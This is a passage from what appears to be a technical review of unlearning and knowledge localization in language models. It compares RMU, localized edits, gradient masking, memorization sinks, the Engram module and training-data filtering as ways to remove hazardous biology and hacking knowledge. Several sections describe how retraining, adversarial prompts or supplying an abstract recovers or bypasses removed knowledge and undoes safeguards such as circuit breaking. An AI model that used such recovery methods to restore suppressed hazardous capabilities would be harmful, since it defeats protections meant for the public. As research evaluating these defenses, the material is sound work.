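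Researchers still use the WMDP benchmark, but often with old models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) ran its WMDP tests on Zephyr-7B, the smallest model in the 2024 paper. Larger and more capable models may have more ways to retrieve the same knowledge, so unlearning may be harder in them than results from Zephyr-7B suggest.

### Choosing where to intervene

With RMU, researchers choose which layers to change based on what works well, without first locating the facts. Researchers disagree about whether it would help to locate the facts and change only the weights that store them. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that it helps, but only with a suitable method of localization.

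Causal tracing and similar methods select components by their effect on the model's answer. According to Guo and colleagues, these methods tend to select components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, because they have large, obvious effects on the output. Editing those components may stop the model from answering one type of question while leaving the fact available to other components. Guo and colleagues instead searched for the MLP layers that look up the fact and add it to the residual stream.

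To find these layers, they trained a decoder on each layer's activations to tell whether each of 1,567 athletes played basketball, baseball or football. They identified the lookup layers as those where the decoder's accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, which do not fall into three categories, they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then looked for MLP layers that influence it through those components.

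In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing only the selected components. They let the main localization methods change the same number of weights. The results are averages over three models with about 7 to 9 billion weights each.

When the questions became multiple-choice, only edits to the lookup layers still worked well, beating the other methods by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. Guo and colleagues then retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. After edits guided by causal tracing, the decoders could also still read the true sport from some early layers with almost perfect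 accuracy.

This is good evidence that an edit can change a model's answers without removing the fact. The evidence that the lookup edits did remove the fact is weaker. With three sports to choose from, a model with no information about an athlete would be right about a third of the time. The 20% recovery is below that, so the false answers probably partly survived the retraining. That would show that the overwriting lasted, but not that the original information was gone.

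The relearning result also comes from just one of their tasks. For facts from CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues used to test ROME, retraining on half the facts restored almost none of the others, whichever components the researchers had edited. The two-weight example predicts this for facts with little overlap. Because so few facts returned after any of the edits, this test cannot show that one edit was more thorough than another.

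Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They ran controlled experiments to test the assumption that identifying and changing particular weights removes unwanted knowledge effectively, and concluded that it does not hold. They therefore reject the idea that restricting a change to selected weights is a sign of effective removal. Hase and colleagues had found that the layer with the strongest causal trace was no better a target for editing than other layers, and Lee and colleagues' result extends that finding to unlearning.

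Other work has found a benefit from localization. *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (Torkzadehmahani, 2025) describes a method that identifies the weights most critical for a given set of training examples, then retrains only those weights on the data to be kept. The method balanced forgetting and accuracy better than earlier methods across several datasets.

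Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by causal tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, so the two sides agree on this point. They disagree about whether a better choice of weights would help. Comparing search methods cannot settle that, because each method may have missed the weights that hold the fact.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, avoided part of this problem by looking at the weights after unlearning. In two models, they found weight vectors that each promote words related to one concept. Existing unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts. But they chose concepts for which they could find such a vector, and many other concepts may not have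 one.

### Private details in known weights

To find out whether the location matters, researchers need facts whose location they already know. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created such facts in *LACUNA* by storing invented people's private details in chosen weights. They used these facts to test unlearning. Chang and colleagues had earlier used a similar approach to test search methods on single memorized sentences.

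The researchers started with two trained models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion, and divided 1,200 invented people into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, drawn from outside the input layer, the last two layers and a few others. When the models trained on text about a person, only the weights assigned to that person's group could change. Training on ordinary text, mixed in to preserve general abilities, could change all the weights. The models learned the people's email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers, and their scores on general tests hardly changed.

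Boglioni and colleagues then tried to remove the details of people in three of the groups while keeping the details of people in the other three. They scored each method's precision by comparing a random weight from the target set with a random weight from outside it. The score is the probability that the method changed the target weight more, or more clearly reversed what training had done to it. A method that changes weights regardless of their location scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

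The best ordinary method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 when removing email addresses from the smaller model. It trains the model away from the unwanted answers without first locating where they are stored. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which select parts of the model before changing them, were no more precise. Yet SimNPO stopped the model from giving the addresses almost as reliably as a method given the exact weights to change, so a method can suppress nearly all the answers with almost no success in finding the stored facts.

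The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model on the details of other invented people, then questioned it repeatedly about the people it was supposed to have forgotten. Many of the addresses returned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and some returned with SimNPO. OracleGrad, the method with the known location, leaked the fewest addresses. It had a precision score of 0.915 and did well at preserving the details of the other people.

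These results favor Guo and colleagues in principle, because changing the right weights can make removal more durable, but they favor Lee and colleagues in practice, because current methods do not find those weights. But for phone and license numbers, the facts returned no more after SimNPO than after OracleGrad, and in one case MemFlex leaked nothing. OracleGrad also uses a different training objective from SimNPO, so knowing the location may not explain the whole difference between them.

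The experiment also doesn't show that models normally store facts this way. Boglioni and colleagues decided where the details would go and prevented training from putting them anywhere else. They note that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized. Even the planted details were localized only in the sense that their location can be given as a list of weights. They would count as distributed if localization meant storage in a particular neuron or layer, because the three target groups together covered 15% of the eligible weights, scattered at random through nearly every layer. In the smaller model, that is well over 100 million weights.

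AlphaEdit may have done badly partly because it changes only the output matrices of selected MLP layers, while the details were scattered over many other matrices. But its precision was no better within the matrices it could change. Kwon and colleagues' trace removal, which edits every layer, left little exact memorization, so coverage may matter too, at least for the model's answers.

### Less overlap, less damage

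According to the table of predictions, removing knowledge should do more damage to other knowledge that overlaps with it. The drop in virology performance under RMU fits this prediction, but a poor choice of training text or a crude method could also explain it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested the prediction more directly by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same.

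Researchers trained six small models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. The researchers used a technique that steered what the models learned from these articles into a small set of weights, and the share of training steps that used it rose from 0% in the first model to 100% in the last. They kept those weights after training because they only wanted models that differed in how closely biology was entangled with other subjects.

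To measure entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the model's final internal vectors over each article and compared the averages for biology with those for unrelated subjects. The two groups moved further apart as the share of special training increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, they compared medicine, chemistry and earth science with the unrelated subjects, and these groups also moved apart, but three to four times less.

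They then applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, none of which used information about how the models had been trained. To compare the models fairly, they evaluated each one at the point where its loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which made the correct next token typically about a third less probable.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Loss of other knowledge in the most separated models |
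|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less probable while training on other text | About 4 times lower than in the most entangled model |
| RMU | Scrambles activations on biology text | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | Trains on other text while moving the weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times lower |

All three methods gave results in the same direction, which is good support for the prediction. The third result is much less certain than the other two because its error ranges overlap. RMU also did little damage to unrelated subjects in any of the models, so a fourfold reduction in that damage was small in absolute terms. One of the less separated models did about as well under RMU as the most separated ones.

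Removing hazardous knowledge did more damage to medicine and other neighboring subjects than to unrelated ones, as expected if overlap causes the damage. Separation also reduced the damage to neighboring subjects under two of the methods, but the results for RMU were unclear. A developer who wants to remove dangerous biology but keep medicine would care most about these neighboring subjects.

Wybitul and colleagues point out that their training technique may have changed the models in ways other than reducing entanglement, and they could not test how far the result extends to models thousands of times larger. Still, the experiment rules out differences in the data or the unlearning method as explanations, which earlier studies of entanglement could not do. It also shows that training can change the amount of overlap, so the side effects of removing a subject depend partly on decisions the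 developer made before anyone tried to remove it.

### Facts, skills and inferences

An invented person's phone number is an ideal target for unlearning because it is a single item that nobody can work out from other facts. Hazardous knowledge includes isolated facts like this, but also skills, such as diagnosing why an experiment failed, and conclusions that a capable reader could draw from ordinary textbooks. Results for phone numbers may therefore be a poor guide to how well unlearning works on a whole field.

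A skill applies to cases absent from the training data, so it can't be removed by deleting a finite list of answers. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) studied the reverse problem, how to keep one skill from a general model and discard the rest. It found that skills often do not correspond neatly to a set of components that can be pruned. However, training with an additional penalty could align the wanted skills with particular components while the model unlearned the others. A skill that is initially spread out can therefore become separable with further training.

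The same paper found that networks sometimes learn a narrow skill only if they also train on a wider range of tasks, because some skills build on others. This could make removal less secure. A model that loses an advanced skill but keeps all the simpler skills it builds on has much less to relearn. Fast relearning would then not show that any of the advanced skill had survived.

Relearning tests therefore need different controls for different kinds of knowledge. Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player in their data to golf. Retraining on half the players restored the original answer for the other half, but a model that had retained nothing about those players could have done the same by learning to answer "basketball" for the whole group. They concluded that the test was not valid for this task. The test was more informative for 64 athletes from different sports, because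 one athlete's sport reveals little about another's.

For a skill, a better control is a second model that never had it but is otherwise as similar as possible. If both models learn the skill equally fast, the model that underwent unlearning has no measurable savings. For hazardous biology, this control is expensive because it has to be trained without the relevant text. A random or much weaker model would be cheaper, but if the unlearned model learned faster than that control, the cause could be either a remnant of the skill or general competence.

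A model can sometimes infer a deleted fact from others it retains, regardless of how it stores facts. Suppose an operator removes the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 but leaves the facts that construction began in 1933 and took about four years. The model can calculate the opening year even if no trace of the deleted fact remains. To prevent this, the operator would also have to remove one of the other two facts or impair the model's arithmetic.

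*FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) classes this kind of failure as "superficial unlearning", a term that covers both methods that leave connected knowledge they should have removed and methods that erase unrelated knowledge. A wider removal erases more of the facts from which a model could reconstruct the target, but it also erases more knowledge that people have good reason to want.

In the bridge example, even if the fact were perfectly localized and an operator deleted exactly the right weights, the model would still give the answer when a question invited it to reason. In the prediction table, a fact's return under a new wording counts as a sign of localized access. That reading is safe only for facts the model cannot infer, such as phone numbers. As models get better at reasoning, there will be fewer such facts in a field like biology, where much of the knowledge is connected.

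Leaving the target out of the training data would not prevent a model from inferring it either, if the data still contained everything needed to do so. For a related reason, Li and colleagues wrote their biology and cybersecurity questions partly about precursors and components, because a model that lacks these is less able to assemble the dangerous whole. But some components also have legitimate uses, and defenders may need them as much as attackers do. Li and colleagues therefore suggest giving most users the unlearned model and letting approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, use the original.

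## Confining hazardous knowledge to chosen weights during training

Boglioni and colleagues removed planted facts more durably when they knew which weights held them, but no ordinary unlearning method found those weights. A developer can avoid the search by choosing, before training, which weights will store knowledge of a hazardous subject, and deleting them after training. Researchers have tried this in small models with some success.

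### Which text may change which weights

A language model's loss rises as the probability it gave to the actual next token falls. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the loss, and then adjusts all the weights slightly. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed multiplying parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text. Weights learn from the text as usual where the mask is 1 and are not changed by it where the mask is 0. The whole model is still used to predict the next token.

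In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights. Whenever the token to predict was "California", they let the gradient through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was most closely aligned with "California", followed by related tokens such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they had routed only "California" there. Increasing the entry's value made the model write about California.

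They then tried to remove virology from a model with 0.7 billion weights. During training, they routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on hazardous biology (by 1.69). They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then tried to restore the biology by retraining on two documents. The remaining effect was modest but specific to biology. The loss on hazardous biology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text, so the correct token was typically about 17% less likely than before in the biology text and 3% less likely in ordinary text.

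Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small removable part of every layer for the target subject. In their larger model, with 254 million weights, this part consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The method treats three kinds of text differently.

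| Text | While the model predicts | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target subject | The whole model is active | Only the removable ones |
| Labeled as safe | The removable weights are set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabeled | The whole model is active | All |

After training, the developer permanently sets the removable weights to zero. During training, the model processes the safe text without these weights, which prepares it for their removal.

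The original method blocked the gradient at the outputs of a few layers. This distorted the learning signal for earlier layers and still let the target text change some weights outside the chosen region. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate the full gradient and discard the part that would change weights outside that region. In their comparison, a model trained with the original method ended with about the same loss that a model trained on filtered text had reached after a fifth of its training.

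### Absorption of unlabeled text

The advantage of masking over leaving hazardous documents out of training is that masking also works on documents nobody labeled, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If a developer could label every hazardous document, it would be simpler to leave them all out. Training on the labeled text creates features in the removable weights. When the model trains on unlabeled text about the same subject, those features already help to predict it, so the other weights have less error to correct.

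For example, suppose a model has one removable weight r and one permanent weight p. Its output is r + p, and the correct output is 1. Training on labeled text changes only r, while training on unlabeled text changes both weights by the same amount.

| Training | r | p | Output after deleting r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled text only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Labeled text until r = 0.9, then unlabeled text | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
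| Equal amounts of both, alternating in small steps | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Absorption therefore works best when the removable weights learn the subject first, or when most of the text has labels. It also requires the removable weights to be active while the model trains on the unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues tested a design with separate modules for target text and other text, only one of which was active at a time. When some target text lacked labels, the other module learned the target subject, so removing the target module no longer made the model worse at that subject.

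Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still leaks into the permanent weights. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the weights meant to hold Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so they put the leakage at 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

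Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million weights. If this trend continued, masking would work better in large models, but the range tested is far too narrow to establish that. Spanish is also easy to isolate because it shares few words with English, whereas hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with medicine.

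The researchers also looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients with the masks switched off. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the removable weights than English text did, but both languages produced updates of nearly the same size to the permanent weights. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters too, so the explanation of absorption is still incomplete.

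### The price of removing biology

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-weight model on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with two filters. The weak filter left out articles labeled as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted them into computing power. A figure of 5% means that ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 5% less computation. The table also gives the number of retraining steps it took to bring each model's biology loss back to that of an ordinary model, including after unlearning with RMU.

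| Method | Cost in biology | Cost in related subjects | Cost in other subjects | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| RMU | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 50 |

The filtered models did better on other subjects because the training time freed by filtering went to those subjects. Masking preserved more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did, and it removed slightly more biology. This is possible because the masked model still trains on medical articles, and some of the biology in them goes into the removable weights.

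The relearning result is the best evidence that masking removes knowledge instead of hiding it. The 350 steps contained 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds of the amount in the original training text, while RMU's 50 steps contained only 13 million. The strictly filtered model also serves as a control because it is similar but had seen little biology. The masked model needed as many steps as the control, so it had no measurable savings, which matches the prediction table's entry for a localized store.

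However, the masked model was slightly less capable overall, which could have slowed its relearning. Shilov and colleagues therefore compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at a matching level of general ability. The masked model took about as long as the weakly filtered one to relearn biology fully, but its loss fell faster at first, probably because some of the biology had remained easy to recover.

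Masking could also produce the full and reduced versions of a model that Li and colleagues suggest for different users. With the standard settings, though, the full version was poor at biology because masking let so few weights learn from the labeled text. Its biology penalty was already 85% before deletion. Looser masking lowered that to 30%, but the penalty after deletion was then 88%, so the reduced version kept more biology knowledge than a filtered model.

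### Separate neurons for repeated passages

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tested how hard it is to remove passages that an ordinary model has memorized because they appeared many times in its training data. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times during training, and in a second model added random strings of tokens to the repeated stories. One gradient-based search method found neurons whose removal erased the stories with random strings while doing little other damage, but it was much less successful with the natural stories. They also proved, for a simplified network, that training tends to store a natural passage in the same directions that support general language ability. These results support the distributed view for ordinary text and suggest that a memory is stored separately mainly when its content is unusual.

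Simple gradient masking did not solve the problem. The masked model learned more slowly, and deleting its memory neurons made it worse at predicting new stories, an effect that grew with training. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this harm to co-adaptation, in which the general neurons learn while the memory neurons are active and come to rely on their output. Co-adaptation may also be why Cloud and colleagues' virology deletion hurt performance on ordinary text so badly. Setting the removable weights to zero on safe text, as Shilov and colleagues do, should reduce co-adaptation.

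Ghosal and colleagues' own method divides each MLP layer into shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of "memorization sinks". In the small-scale experiments, the pool held 30% of the neurons. Each passage has an identification number that selects a fixed subset of the pool, and the rest of the pool stays off while the model trains on that passage. Patterns that the passage has in common with other text grow stronger in the shared neurons. A memory of its exact wording also begins to form there, but training on other passages tends to overwrite it before the passage is repeated. The sink neurons are active less often and are overwritten less, so the memory accumulates in them. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

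In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorized and new stories. The models were about as good at predicting new stories as ordinary models that had seen the same repetitions. The method still worked with errors in 10% of the identification numbers, but much less well with errors in 50%. Ghosal and colleagues had not yet tested whether an attacker could extract the remaining memories.

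Memorization sinks suit private letters and copyrighted passages better than hazardous facts. A fact about a pathogen may appear in a hundred documents, each with different wording and its own number, and the shared neurons would then learn the fact because it recurs. Ghosal and colleagues suggest numbering text by topic instead, which would require topic labels.

### DeepSeek's Engram module

Masking divides up an ordinary transformer, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek added a separate component, called Engram, for names and stock phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents Engram as a way to make models more efficient, not to remove anything from them, but it also gives part of the model's memory an exact address.

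1. At each token, the module takes the phrases formed by the last two and last three tokens, such as "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
2. A fixed formula converts each phrase into a row number in each of eight tables. Training fills in the rows but doesn't affect which row a phrase gets.
3. The module joins the rows into one vector, from which two learned matrices compute a key k and a value v.
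4. It compares k with the residual stream vector h, after scaling both to a standard size. The result is a gate α = σ(h·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in h and the function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1.
5. The module adds αv to the residual stream, along with a small correction based on neighboring tokens. If the phrase doesn't fit the context, α is close to zero and the module adds little.

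Possible phrases far outnumber rows, so unrelated phrases share rows. But each table uses a different formula, so two phrases are unlikely to share all eight of their rows. Each phrase thus has a small distributed trace whose location anyone can calculate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model whose tables contain 196 billion weights. At each token, the model reads 48 rows, or about 12,000 of those weights. A Qwen model also has layers of this kind, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026).

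Cheng and colleagues tested a model with 27 billion weights by switching the module off after training. The model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage the model has just read. They conclude that the module is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the rest of the model had never operated without the module. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch can distort the results. A comparison model with as many weights but no module scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and the model with the module scored 50.7%. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn nearly as many of these facts without the tables. When the module was turned off, the model's score fell to about 15%, which is 29% of its original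 score, so it had come to depend on the tables for answers that could have been stored elsewhere.

The module might also supply access to facts rather than the facts themselves. Its gate opens at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great", which suggests that it helps recognize names, as entity cells seem to do in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the module raised the score by only 0.2 points on PopQA, another test of factual questions, but by 5 points on BBH, a reasoning test. With the module, the model's fifth layer resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the comparison model. Both results are consistent with the module replacing some of the processing that early layers otherwise use to assemble names.

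An operator could calculate which rows the model looks up for a pathogen's name and blank them. But this would disturb every other phrase that uses those rows, and the model would look up different rows for a question that described the pathogen without naming it. Cheng and colleagues switched off the whole module, which leaves open how well a single name could be removed.

### Leaving the text out

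The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove the relevant documents from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology related to weapons, training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. Their strong filter discarded every flagged document, over 8% of the total. In the final stage of training, their weaker filter passed flagged documents to a second model and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

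The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used questions from the WMDP benchmark, but they had to discard many because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, well above chance. On a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

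The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology text. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models. This is what we would expect if circuit breaking blocks access to a trace, while filtering prevents the trace from forming.

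A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood further training combined with the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to have the same weakness.

Filtering and masking also differ when the labels miss a hazardous document. With filtering, the whole model learns from it, whereas masking can confine part of that learning to weights that the developer will delete. A harmless document labeled as hazardous is largely wasted under both methods, because filtering removes it and masking confines what the model learns from it to those weights. Such false positives can be common. Shilov and colleagues report that O'Brien's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous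 documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before making the weights public. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed hacking material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

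The likely reason is that hacking relies heavily on general programming ability. To exploit a flaw in a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it can fail, and keep testing and revising an attack. Ordinary programming tasks teach all of these skills. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as facts about particular pathogens. But much of what a model needs to exploit software comes from text and tasks that no developer would want to leave out.

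But the case is weak evidence about filtering the original training data. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) notes that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If the base had already learned about hacking, removing material from the later stage could not undo that. Moonshot may also have missed some of the material. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to train two models from scratch, one with the hacking material and one without, and give both the same further training in programming.

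Masking would face the same difficulty, because ordinary code would teach the permanent weights to program, and that ability would remain after the removable weights were deleted. If absorption moved part of ordinary programming into the removable weights, deleting them would also harm skills that users want. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, but they accept that removing one ability may unavoidably damage others that depend on it.

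### Excitability and masks

Masking resembles the experiments in which Han and colleagues gave some amygdala neurons extra CREB before training and later killed them. In both cases, researchers influence which units will learn and then destroy them, and the remaining units can still learn.

The resemblance is weaker during learning. Neurons with extra CREB are more excitable and tend to win the competition to store a memory, but other neurons can still compete. Masking involves no competition, because labeled text cannot change the permanent weights. The mask also depends on what the text is about, whereas extra CREB favors the same neurons for whatever the mouse learns while they are excitable. To match masking, a biologist would have to make one set of neurons available for fear memories and another for all other memories.

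Absorption of unlabeled text is a better match, since no mask applies and the removable weights have to compete for the text. But they win because they already predict it, not because they are more excitable. This is more like the competition between two signals that precede the same shock in a conditioning experiment.

Han's control, which killed random neurons instead, would also be useful for models. Researchers could delete an equally large random set of neurons from a masked model and measure its loss on biology and other subjects. This would show how much of the damage comes from deleting that many neurons, regardless of which ones.

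### Deciding before training

Shilov and colleagues applied their method to models with up to 254 million weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Their models were too small to give meaningful results on the WMDP questions, so the evidence for removal is higher loss on biology text. They also caution that truly hazardous material is probably much rarer than biology in Wikipedia. With fewer labeled examples, the removable weights might not learn enough to absorb the knowledge in unlabeled ones.

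Results also depend on choices developers must make in advance. Cloud and colleagues found their method sensitive to which text they routed, where they routed it and how strongly they masked the gradient. This made it hard to remove the targeted knowledge while preserving general ability. For a large model, testing each new choice of settings could require another expensive training run.

The developer must also choose the target subject before training begins, whereas unlearning can start from any finished model, including one whose training data is no longer available. If the developer discovers a hazard only after training, deleting the removable weights will not help unless they happen to contain the hazardous knowledge. Otherwise, the developer must train again or search the finished model for that knowledge.
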